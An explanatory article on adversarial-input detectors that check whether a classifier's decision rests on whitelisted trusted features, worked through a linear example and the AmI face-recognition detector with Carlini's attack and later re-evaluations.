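# Detecting adversarial inputs by checking whether a decision rests on trusted features

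## What an adversarial input is, and how a list of trusted features could expose one

An adversarial input is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make the model give a wrong answer. The defences in this family examine why the model reached its decision, whereas many others look for traces of tampering in the input itself. The defender draws up a whitelist of features that a decision may rest on, and flags any input whose decision rests on something else. For example, a face recogniser should tell people apart by their eyes, noses and mouths. If it identifies someone, correctly or not, from faint speckle in the background, something has probably gone wrong.

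### Classifiers, attackers and detectors

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as harmless and malicious programs, or a thousand kinds of object. It takes an input as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. With only two classes, it can use a single score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature is any property the model can use in a decision, such as a pixel, a file attribute, an object part, or the activity of a unit inside a neural network (a model made of layers of simple units, where each unit combines the outputs of the previous layer).

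The attacker starts from an input x₀ that the classifier gets right and searches its neighbourhood. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, give two standard forms of the search. The attacker can look for the smallest change that lands in the wrong class, or can fix a limit e on the size of the change and push the score of the wrong class c′ as high as the limit permits:

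maximise f_c′(x) subject to distance(x, x₀) ≤ e

That limit is the perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the defender assumes, perhaps wrongly, the attacker can make. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that most work measures the change with a mathematical norm, and that the right set of changes depends on the domain. A common choice is the max norm, which allows every feature to change by up to e at the same time. It describes faint noise spread over a photograph well, but poorly describes someone putting on specially printed glasses, which change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone.

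A tiny budget can be enough to fool a classifier because small changes to many features add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* using the simplest possible model, a weighted sum of the features. If each feature moves by e in the direction of its weight's sign, every move pushes the score the same way. With n features and an average weight of size m, the score shifts by e × m × n. The shift can be large for an image, which has a great many features, even though the budget per feature stays fixed. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% with a budget of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them, and changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large image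 classifier, with a budget of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Liu and colleagues separate white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who see only its outputs and can train an imitation to practise on. For a defence that adds a detector, it matters more whether the attacker knows about the detector. An unaware attacker knows only the model, while an informed attacker also knows the detector and the whitelist, and designs the attack against all three. A good result against unaware attackers shows that ordinary attacks leave a trace, but not how hard it would be to remove that trace.

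*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector as a defense that operates once a model is in use. The detector labels each query as adversarial or benign and leaves the classifier unchanged. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every input has a perfect detection rate but also flags every legitimate input.

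Whether a detector is practical usually depends more on its false positive rate than on its detection rate. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 inputs are adversarial, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 5% of legitimate inputs. It then flags 9 adversarial inputs and about 500 legitimate ones, so more than 98% of its alarms are false.

### Three ways to compute an attribution

To check what a decision rests on, the defender needs an attribution, a score for how much each feature contributed to that decision. The features with the highest scores are the decisive features. Dozens of methods for computing attributions exist, and most build on one of three ideas.

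The cheapest is the gradient. In a linear model the weight of a feature gives its influence directly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this over to neural networks by replacing the network, close to the input in question, with its best linear approximation. The attribution of feature i is then the slope of the class score S in the direction of that feature:

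gradientᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ, computed at the input x

A large slope marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for every pixel. Liu and colleagues point out that the same slopes, with their signs reversed, can be used to construct an attack.

A more direct idea is to remove one feature at a time and see what happens to the score:

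removalᵢ = S(x) − S(x with xᵢ set to 0)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) gives an early example of removing features to explain a decision. A grey square was moved across an image, and the probability of the correct class dropped sharply whenever the square covered the object. Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that many explanation methods simulate removing features, and that they differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. These choices can change the explanation. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered parts of one image with grey patches of several sizes, and only the bigger patches picked out the main subject.

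Removing features singly goes wrong when they work together. If either of two features suffices for a decision, removing one changes nothing, and both get an attribution of zero. Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a joint payoff among players, deal with this by adding each feature to every possible combination of the others. Write v(T) for the model's output when only the features in the set T are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

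φᵢ = Σ over all sets T without i of [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

The second bracket is the change in the model's output when feature i joins the set T. The first is the probability that exactly the members of T come before i when all d features arrive in random order. So φᵢ is the average change in output when feature i arrives, and the values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output with every feature present and its output with none. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, the best-known family of methods for estimating these values. The values have to be estimated because the exact calculation covers 2^d sets. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features, and even a small image has thousands of pixels.

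Slopes and contributions can rank features in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments, x₁ and x₂, whose total value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The second investment's slope is almost ten times the first's. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would contribute $105,000 to the final sum and the second $10,000. The slope is the right guide for deciding where to put the next dollar or, for an attacker, which input to change. Detection requires the contribution, because the aim is to establish what the present decision rests on.

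### What makes a feature robust

Informally, a robust feature is one that still predicts the right label after any change the attacker is allowed to make. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supply the formal version. Take two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and let a feature be any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

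E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees on average after the attacker has done the worst possible thing to each input, where Δ is the set of changes within the budget:

E[ minimum over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. A feature that is robust at one budget may not be robust at a larger one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to many classes by giving each feature one output per class and using the output for the true class.

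Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial data set that illustrates this contrast. One feature, x₁, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are almost entirely noise, but each is shifted slightly towards the correct label, by an amount η. The average of these weak features predicts the label with more than 99% accuracy if η is at least 3/√d, which is 0.03 for 10,000 features. An attacker who can then change every feature by 0.06 can reverse the shifts, making the average wrong more than 99% of the time. The same attack barely changes x₁, which is always +1 or −1 before the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on such data, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on clean inputs has at most 19% accuracy under this attack.

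A detector for these data might have only x₁ on its whitelist. The classifier gives x₁ a little weight but relies mostly on the many weak features, and the detector flags any decision that disagrees with x₁. Nearly every attack flips the weak features and leaves x₁ unchanged, so the detection rate is about 95%. But on about 5% of legitimate inputs, x₁ indicates the wrong class while the weak features together indicate the right one, and the detector flags those too. These false positives come from the data, and a better attribution method would not remove them, because part of the classifier's accuracy comes from features that an attacker can flip.

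A whitelisted feature is also not necessarily robust. Ilyas and colleagues stress that ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not, so a defender who compiles the whitelist by recording what the model relies on for clean data may well include fragile features. According to Crawford and colleagues, some attacks exploit blind spots specific to one trained model rather than any predictive feature, robust or fragile.

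### The four parts of a whitelist detector

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea behind these detectors with an image of a sandal that an attacker altered until a model classified it as a shirt. A map of the pixels that led to that decision looks nothing like the map for a real shirt. A working detector based on this observation needs four components.

The detector first needs a way to find the decisive features of the decision in front of it. This is usually one of the attribution methods above, applied to pixels, file attributes or internal units. It also needs the whitelist, which the defender prepares in advance, either one list for all decisions or a separate list for each class. Then comes a measure of how far the decisive features and the whitelist agree. A simple one is the share of the support for the predicted class that comes from the whitelist. If φᵢ is the contribution of feature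 i towards the class the model chose, then

agreement = (sum of the positive φᵢ on the whitelist) ÷ (sum of all the positive φᵢ)

Finally, the detector flags the input when agreement falls below a threshold. Defenders can set this threshold by running the detector on legitimate inputs and choosing a value that gives an acceptable false positive rate.

Each component can fail separately. The attribution method may identify the wrong features, or the list may contain features that an attacker can easily change. A crude measure of agreement can miss a real difference, and a threshold strict enough to stop attacks may also block too many honest users.

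### A worked example with 22 features

Take a classifier with the score

score = x₁ + x₂ + 0.2(x₃ + … + x₂₂)

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. Two features have a weight of 1 and twenty have a weight of 0.2. The whitelist is {x₁, x₂}. Each feature contributes its weight times its value to the score, so the reference point, where no feature contributes, is an input of all zeros. The detector flags an input if less than half of the contribution towards the predicted class comes from the whitelist.

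The clean input has x₁ = x₂ = −0.5 and zeros elsewhere. It scores −1, which makes it class B, and all of the support for class B comes from features on the whitelist.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to e. Raising the two strong features, x₁ and x₂, by e adds 2e to the score. Raising the twenty weak features by e adds 20 × 0.2 × e = 4e, twice as much. The score becomes −1 + 6e, so without a detector the attack succeeds once e exceeds 1/6, about 0.17.

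At e = 0.2, the attacker sets x₁ and x₂ to −0.3 and each of the others to 0.2. The score is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, so the classifier outputs class A. But x₁ and x₂ still count toward class B, and all the support for class A comes from features outside the whitelist, so the detector flags the input.

An informed attacker knows this will happen. While x₁ and x₂ are both negative, the whitelist contributes nothing towards class A, and changing the other twenty features can't help. The attacker has to make at least one of the two positive, which takes a budget e above 0.5 because both start at −0.5. The attack is easy once the budget is just above 0.5. With e = 0.51, the attacker sets x₁ = x₂ = 0.01, leaves everything else at zero, and gets a score of 0.02 with all of the support coming from trusted features.

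| Input | x₁ and x₂ | Each of x₃ to x₂₂ | Score | Class | Support from whitelist | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | B | 100% | No |
| Unaware attack, e = 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A | 0% | Yes |
| Informed attack, e = 0.51 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | A | 100% | No |
| Legitimate member of class A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | A | 33% | Yes |

The whitelist triples the perturbation an attack needs, from 1/6 to 1/2, but doesn't make the attack impossible. Its value therefore depends on how large a perturbation the real attacker can make. It stops an attacker limited to 0.3, but not one who can reach 0.6. The last row shows a drawback, which is that an honest input whose evidence is spread over many weak features is hard for this detector to distinguish from an attack.

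The choice of attribution method matters even here. If the defender used plain gradients, the attributions would be the model's weights, which are 1 for each of the two whitelisted features and 0.2 for each of the other twenty. These weights are the same for every input, so the whitelist's share would always be 2 out of 6, and the detector would flag every input.

The result also depends on the reference point used to compute attributions. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee's formula for the attribution of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value in the data. The example so far has implicitly assumed that those averages are zero. Suppose instead that most of the data belong to class B and the average input equals the clean one, with x₁ and x₂ at −0.5. Raising x₁ from −0.5 to −0.25 now counts as a contribution towards class A, although x₁ is still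 negative. An informed attacker can raise x₁ and x₂ by 0.25 each, which adds 0.5 to the score, and raise the weak features by 0.125 each, which adds another 0.5. The score reaches zero with exactly half of the contribution coming from whitelisted features, so an attacker with any budget above 0.25 can get past both the classifier and the detector. With the same model, whitelist and threshold, the detector now raises the budget needed for an attack by half instead of tripling it.

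### Where a neural network differs

In the 22-feature model, the attributions are exact. Once the defender has fixed a reference point, multiplying a feature's slope by its distance from that point gives exactly what the feature adds to the score, and removing the feature or computing its Shapley value gives the same number. Ancona and colleagues proved that this agreement is special to linear behaviour. They compared four gradient-based methods and removal by whether the attributions of any group of features add up to the effect of removing the whole group. All five meet that condition for groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In a network, features interact, and one number per feature cannot record the interactions.

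Even in a model with two features, the choice of reference point can change whether the detector flags an input. Sarpong and Commey take the model x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), where its output is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the Shapley value gives each feature half the credit. So does Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the slope along a straight line from the reference point to the input. With (1, 0) as the reference point, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₂. Both answers are correct, but if only x₁ is on the whitelist and the threshold is one half, the detector passes the input in the first case and flags it in the second. On real models, different methods also often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5.

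*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more negative result. It applies to methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose attributions sum to the total change in output and which treat each feature separately when the model has no interactions between features. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only the attributions cannot be sure of beating random guessing about how the model responds when a feature changes. A feature with zero attribution may still affect the output, and raising a feature with positive attribution may lower the output. The theorem shows only that such models exist, so a given network may behave better, but the paper also reports failures on eight standard data sets.

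Recent measurements inside models are not encouraging either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features' activity directly. The scores correlated with measured importance at only 0.26 to 0.28, and showed no significant correlation with the direction of the effect. Direction is the information a whitelist detector needs most. In the 22-feature example, the only evidence of the attack at e = 0.2 was that x₁ and x₂ pointed the wrong way.

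Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. A detector can do something similar. In the example, setting x₃ to x₂₂ back to zero on the attacked input brings the score to −0.6, and the decision reverts to class B. This is direct evidence that the attacked decision rested on features outside the list. Applying the same test to a network requires choosing what "back to zero" means for an image or a sentence, and a half-blanked image may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

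Attackers can deliberately exploit the gap between attribution and behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite attacks that control both a network's prediction and its explanation with changes too small to notice. In the linear example, an informed attacker had to push x₁ or x₂ past zero, because only that would make the whitelist appear to support class A. In a network, it may be enough to change the trusted features' attributions while barely changing the features themselves, which can be much easier.

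## Face recognition: a list of neurons tied to eyes, nose and mouth

Face recognition suits a whitelist well because people can say beforehand which features should decide the answer. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced AmI, a detector that uses the eyes, nose and mouth as those features, and tested it on VGG-Face, a widely used network that identifies people from photographs of their faces.

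Tao and colleagues' leading example is a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher, altered too faintly for anyone to notice, which the VGG-Face network identifies as the actor A.J. Buckley. Because Fisher's eyes, nose and mouth look the same as before, they concluded that the wrong answer can't depend on those features and must come from neurons (the network's internal units) that correspond to nothing a person would recognise. If that is right, strengthening the neurons for eyes, noses and mouths while weakening the others should leave the identification of an unaltered photo the same but change that of an adversarial one.

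### Finding the neurons for a nose

To make the list, a program called dlib first marks out the parts of the face in a training photograph, and a person labels them. Tao and colleagues' released code covers the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. For each part, AmI runs a substitution test and a preservation test on every neuron.

In the substitution test for the nose, AmI pastes other people's noses onto the photograph and leaves the rest of the face alone. It then records how far each neuron's activity moves:

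change = | activity on the original − activity on the edited picture |

A neuron passes if its change is larger than the median change in its layer. AmI repeats this for ten photographs and takes a majority vote.

The preservation test reverses the edit. AmI copies the nose from the original photograph onto other people's faces, so that the nose is the only part that stays the same. Here a neuron passes if its change is no larger than the layer's median. The nose list consists of the neurons, from any layer, that pass both tests:

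nose list = {change > median when only the nose is replaced} ∩ {change ≤ median when only the nose is kept}

Substitution alone would select too many neurons. A neuron that responds to skin colour anywhere on the face will change when the nose is replaced, but it will also change when the nose is kept and the rest of the face is replaced, so the preservation test removes it. Tao and colleagues wanted a two-way link, in which a change of nose changes the neuron and a change in the neuron implies a change of nose. They had no practical way to test the second half directly, but it is logically equivalent to "if the nose does not change, the neuron does not change", which the preservation test can check.

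They swapped noses instead of covering them with a black rectangle because a face recogniser has to tell one nose from another. Covering a nose only shows which neurons respond to whether a nose is present.

The resulting lists are short, with at most 19 neurons from any layer, although the layers contain between 64 and 4,096. The counts that Tao and colleagues give for each layer add up to 72 neurons for the nose and 104 for the mouth. All four lists together contain at most 306 of about 13,900 neurons, or roughly 2%. If the two tests were independent, about a quarter of each layer would pass both. Far fewer do, which suggests that a neuron that reacts strongly to one kind of edit usually reacts strongly to the other, and so fails the preservation test.

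Both tests compare a neuron with the median of its layer, which limits what can be concluded from the list. On any one photograph, about half the neurons in a layer will exceed the median, even if the layer has nothing to do with noses. A neuron that passes both tests is more sensitive to the nose, and less sensitive to the rest of the face, than the typical neuron in its layer. It may still respond to other things, and the network may make little use of it when identifying people.

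Tao and colleagues checked the lists by training a small classifier to tell, from the listed neurons alone, whether a picture contained a given face part. On photographs from VGG-Face's own data set, it was right 94% of the time for the left eye, 93.5% for the right eye, 98.5% for the nose and 99% for the mouth. A classifier that used the network's final layer of 4,096 face features instead scored between 83% and 95.5%. The listed neurons also did better on a second data set with different people, though by a smaller margin. These results suggest that the listed neurons carry information about eyes, noses and mouths. But the check measures only whether a part is present, which Tao and colleagues had already rejected as a basis for identifying anyone. It also used only clean photographs, so it could not show whether the link between the neurons and the face parts holds under attack.

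### Boosting, damping and comparing

AmI builds an altered copy of the network, without further training, and checks whether the copy gives the same answer as the original. It never computes an attribution.

In the altered copy, every listed neuron with activity v gets the new activity

v′ = ε·v + (1 − exp(−(v − min) / (β·σ)))·v

Here min is the lowest activity, σ is the standard deviation of the listed neurons' activity in that layer, and ε and β are settings the defender chooses. Tao and colleagues give ε = 1.15 and β = 60, which they say they picked using 100 clean images. The formula multiplies the neuron's activity by a number between 1.15 and 2.15, with larger boosts for more active neurons.

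The smaller β is, the faster the boost grows as a neuron's activity rises above the minimum. For a neuron whose activity is three standard deviations above the minimum, the multiplier is 1.20 with β = 60 and 1.60 with β = 5. AmI applies the boost layer by layer, so even modest differences compound through the network.

A neuron off the list keeps its activity unless it exceeds μ, the mean activity of the listed neurons in its layer. In that case the new activity is

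v′ = exp(−(v − μ) / (α·σ))·v

with α = 100. This damping is gentle. A neuron one standard deviation above the mean loses 1% of its activity, and one ten standard deviations above loses about 10%.

In some layers, AmI also distorts the activity of the unlisted neurons. This activity forms a grid that roughly follows the layout of the picture. AmI trims the edges of the grid, for example from 28 × 28 to 24 × 24, and stretches what remains back to full size. Tao and colleagues count this as part of the weakening and report only the combined effect, so it's unclear how much of the result comes from reducing the neurons' activity and how much from blurring and shifting it.

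The detector runs each photograph through both networks and flags it if they output different people. Of the four components of a whitelist detector, only the list is explicit, and the comparison serves as the other three. A decision counts as resting on the whitelist if it stays the same after the alteration. Instead of a separate threshold, the detector uses the settings α, β and ε, which control the strength of the alteration. A stronger alteration will change more answers on both adversarial and ordinary photographs.

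### Results against seven attacks

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven attacks, with 100 adversarial photographs for each. Two of the attacks add a visible patch or a pair of patterned glasses to the picture. Three are versions of an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong answer. One version limits the number of altered pixels, another the overall distance from the original, and the third the largest change to any one pixel. The last two attacks move every pixel along the sign of its gradient, either once or in several small steps. For the five attacks that aim at a particular wrong person, the researchers chose that person in two ways, which makes twelve settings in all.

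AmI flagged 94% of the adversarial photographs on average. It also flagged 9.91% of legitimate ones, and 8.97% of 1,000 photographs from CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity faces. Tao and colleagues also tested feature squeezing, an earlier detector that reduces a picture's colour depth, smooths the picture and checks whether the network's answer changes. Feature squeezing detected 55% of adversarial photographs and wrongly flagged 23.32% of legitimate ones.

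AmI did far better than feature squeezing, but a false positive rate near 10% is very high for a system that checks faces. If 10 in 10,000 inputs were adversarial, as in the earlier example, about 99% of AmI's alarms would be false.

Tao and colleagues then removed parts of AmI to see which ones mattered. The averages in the table cover all twelve settings.

| Version | Average detection rate | Range on patches and glasses | False positive rate |
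|---|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 94% | 85–98% | 9.91% |
| Weakening only | 89% | 71–97% | 7.87% |
| Strengthening only | 58% | 8–19% | 2.33% |
| List from substitution test only | 95% | 96–98% | 20.41% |
| List from preservation test only | 90% | 69–96% | 30.61% |
| Without left-eye neurons | 92% | 75–99% | 18.37% |
| Without right-eye neurons | 90% | 73–96% | 18.08% |
| Without nose neurons | 93% | 78–99% | 27.41% |
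| Without mouth neurons | 91% | 74–97% | 20.99% |

The two-way test is justified, because using either half alone at least doubles the false positives. The rows with one part of the face left out are harder to reconcile with the theory behind AmI. Without the nose neurons, the detection rate falls by only one point, but the false positive rate nearly triples, from about a tenth of honest users to 27.41%. That increase makes the detector much worse, although Tao and colleagues judged AmI robust to the choice of facial parts because detection fell so little.

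The same rows also suggest that catching attacks doesn't depend much on which neurons are on the list. A complete list mainly reduces false alarms on legitimate photographs, because it keeps the altered network close enough to the original to keep recognising people. Adversarial photographs, however, get a different answer under almost every version of the alteration. A list of the same length made of randomly chosen neurons would have been a useful control, but the published ablations don't include one.

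A simpler explanation for this pattern doesn't involve eyes or noses. An attack that searches for the smallest sufficient change will usually stop just inside the wrong class, where nearly any disturbance to the network can move the answer out of that class. Consistent with this, strengthening alone catches 90% to 100% of the photographs from two of the three Carlini and Wagner attacks, which keep the change small, but at most 19% of those with patches or glasses, where the attacker makes large changes to a limited area. Glasses also sit over the eyes, so boosting the eye neurons may well boost the network's response to the glasses.

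The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Attacks Meet Interpretability* in 2018 and published the paper's three reviews alongside it. The reviewers questioned the use of only ten photographs, the manual labelling and the choice of facial parts, and one asked why strengthening failed on patches and glasses. None of them asked what would happen if an attacker knew about the detector. The conference gave the paper a spotlight presentation, a distinction for about 3% of submissions.

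### An attacker who tried again

A few months later Nicholas Carlini, then at Google Brain, published a short evaluation of AmI whose abstract consists of the single word "No." Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, made no attempt to design an attack against the detector. His procedure was to

1. pick a wrong person at random;
2. alter the photograph until the original network identified it as that person with high confidence, ignoring the altered network entirely;
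3. run the result through both networks, and start again with another random person if they disagreed.

The median number of attempts was 25. For every photograph, Carlini eventually found an adversarial version that both networks assigned to the same wrong person, so the detection rate on the final set was 0%. AmI's false positive rate on unmodified photographs was higher than that.

A photograph misclassified with high confidence lies well inside the wrong class, so mildly altering the network is less likely to change the answer. Carlini noted that the same approach had already worked against other detectors when he and Wagner studied ten of them in 2017.

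The 94% and 0% figures conflict less than they seem to, because Tao and colleagues measured how often AmI catches a single adversarial photograph, while Carlini measured whether an attacker who keeps trying will get one through. If every attempt fooled the original network, as Carlini's description implies, and each had the same chance of getting past AmI, a median of 25 attempts corresponds to a chance of about 3% per attempt. AmI would then have flagged about 97% of single attempts.

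How much the difference matters in practice depends on how many times the attacker can fail. Someone with a copy of both networks can run all 25 attempts at home and present only the one that works, while someone standing at a locked door may get three tries before a guard comes over. The attacker in Carlini's test is unaware of the detector while altering each photograph, but needs to learn whether the result got through. Carlini chose this weak attacker to show that even an attack that ignores the defence defeats it. He admits in a footnote that he also didn't want to work with Caffe, the software framework AmI's code used. He expected an attack aimed at the detector to be much more efficient, but didn't run one.

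The test also didn't measure how long it would take to impersonate a chosen person. Carlini drew a new random person for each attempt, so the attacker couldn't choose which wrong identity they ended up with. Any wrong identity is enough for someone who wants to avoid recognition, but someone who wants to pass as a particular employee needs a specific one.

Carlini's attack used a small perturbation budget. Each pixel could change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas he gives 8/255, or about 0.031, as the limit in most earlier work. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* doesn't state a budget or describe what the attacker is supposed to know. Tao and colleagues supplied the figure of 0.01 in private correspondence, so AmI failed at the budget its own designers had in mind.

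### Lowering β from 60 to 5

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) replied in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* after trying to reproduce both results. They found that AmI's performance depends heavily on its settings. When they lowered β from 60 to 5, AmI detected all the photographs from Carlini's attack that had previously evaded it.

Two of them, Ma and Ye, later published fuller figures in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025). They first ran AmI with the published β of 60 on the original paper's attacks, using the same code and data. Their detection rates were much lower than those of Tao and colleagues: 19% and 40% for the two patch settings, 36% and 44% for glasses, and 66% and 61% for the two gradient attacks. They could match the original figures exactly by choosing β separately for each: 8 for patches, 19 and 16.5 for glasses,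 and 12 and 14 for the gradient attacks.

Ma and Ye infer that the published detection rates came from tuning β. Matching those rates exactly is weak evidence for this, because if detection rises steadily as β falls, some value of β will reproduce almost any rate. The low rates at β = 60 are better evidence that the published results did not come from the published setting. A defender could not tune β this way in practice, because it requires knowing the attack in advance.

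They next used Carlini's code to produce 6,705 photographs and sorted them by the two networks' outputs. AmI passes a photograph when the outputs match and flags it when they differ.

| Original network | Altered network | AmI's response | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person | Right person | Passes | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right person | Wrong person | Flags | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong person | Right person | Flags | 4 | 0 |
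| Wrong person | Same wrong person | Passes | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong person | Different wrong person | Flags | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At β = 5, AmI flagged nearly every photograph. It flagged all 1,320 that fooled the original network, which is where the perfect detection rate comes from, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 that the network still got right, or about 92%. Ma and Ye present the perfect score as a sign of AmI's promise and don't discuss the 92%.

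The 5,385 photographs came from an attack that failed to change the original network's answer. Unaltered photographs might trigger fewer alarms, but Ma and Ye give no separate false positive rate for them at β = 5. They also wrongly criticize the original evaluation for testing only adversarial photographs, because Tao and colleagues reported false positive rates on two sets of legitimate ones.

Something is wrong with the comparison between the two columns. Their totals differ by 2,441 photographs, and the number that fooled the original network rises from 13 to 1,320. Changing β can't have caused that rise, because β affects only the altered network. If the 4,264 photographs are a subset of the 6,705, then more than half of the remaining 2,441 must have fooled the original network, compared with 0.3% of the first batch. That could happen if the two batches were very different, but nothing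 in the paper explains why they would be. Ma and Ye write that 4,264 of the attacks ran "successfully", yet all but 13 left the original network's answer correct, so "successfully" can't mean that the attacks fooled that network.

So β may not explain the whole difference between the columns. The 92% comes from a single column and doesn't depend on the comparison, although an unexplained fault in that run could affect it too. The evidence that AmI catches the attacks it missed at β = 60 when β is lowered to 5 comes from only three photographs, which the altered network then assigned to new wrong people.

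Even if the numbers were reliable, they would cover only photographs that an attacker made without looking at the altered network. None of the 1,320 got past AmI at β = 5, so an attacker may no longer succeed just by trying again. An informed attacker would search for a photograph that both networks assign to the same wrong person, and neither re-test included such a search.

AmI's results also varied with the machine it ran on. Ma and Ye tested it on small sets of photographs, using the PyTorch software framework on Windows and a Mac and the Caffe framework on Linux. AmI flagged two of three adversarial photographs on Windows, two of four on the Mac and none of four on Linux. One photograph of the same person fooled the original network on Linux and the Mac but not on Windows. These counts are too small to rank the systems, but they fit the idea that many of these photographs lie close to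 a boundary between two people, where slight differences in arithmetic or in the converted model can change the answer.

### Whether wrong answers bypass eyes and noses

Tao and colleagues reasoned that since Isla Fisher's nose looks the same in both pictures, the network's mistake cannot depend on her nose. This inference from the picture to the neurons fails, because her nose can look unchanged to a person while the neurons that normally respond to noses behave as they would for somebody else's. The wrong decision could then depend on neurons in the whitelist.

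For each photograph that Carlini got past AmI, the network gave the same wrong answer after AmI boosted the trusted neurons and weakened the rest. AmI treats this agreement as the sign of a decision based on eyes, nose and mouth. The result gives some support to the idea that the wrong answers were based on those features, but it isn't conclusive, because the alteration seems to be mild at β = 60. In Ma and Ye's re-test, the original and altered networks disagreed on only 20 of 4,264 photographs.

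The results at β = 5 are more informative, if the run was sound. A photograph of Fisher still shows her face, so if the trusted neurons still represented it accurately, strongly boosting them should make the network identify her again. But the altered network identified the right person in none of the 1,320 photographs that fooled the original network. It was right about only 437 of all 6,705 photographs, so AmI was comparing the original network with one that had largely stopped working.

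Before AmI existed, Dong, Su and colleagues had studied what happens inside a network during an attack. For *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), they altered each of 50,000 photographs of everyday objects in ten ways, each aimed at a different wrong class, and compared the real and altered pictures that most strongly activated each neuron. In VGG-16, a network with the same basic design as VGG-Face, one neuron appeared to detect bird heads. Among the altered pictures, it responded to all sorts of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds, but not to pictures that showed birds. Its activity matched the network's answer rather than the picture's contents, and Dong and colleagues found the same tendency across neurons that seemed to stand for objects or their parts.

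Even a network trained only to recognise one facial attribute can be easy to fool. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) trained 40 separate networks, each for one attribute, such as a big nose or wavy hair. They tried to reverse each network's answer on 1,000 photographs with changes too small to see. They succeeded with most of the photographs for "big nose" and "young", but never for "wavy hair" or "wearing a necklace". So features that people recognise easily, such as a big nose, aren't always robust in a network.

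Concept bottleneck models are a stricter test of the claim. These networks make every decision through a layer of human-named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, so a whitelist of those concepts would cover everything the final decision uses. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, showed on a standard set of bird photographs that small changes to the pixels can manipulate the concept layer and cause misclassification, even though the wrong decision still passes through the named concepts. Language models have a similar weakness. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) showed that small changes to a text can switch off internal features that researchers have labelled with human concepts.

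An attacker can also change the visible face. *Adv-Attribute* (2022) describes an attack that makes inconspicuous edits to several facial attributes instead of adding noise to the pixels. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) predicts which attributes matter most for a given photograph and changes those first. People still see the same person in the result. None of the seven attacks in AmI's tests worked this way. Noise and visible features aren't entirely separate, however. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that removing excess noise from apparently random perturbations and assembling the incomplete pieces reveals recognisable parts of other objects.

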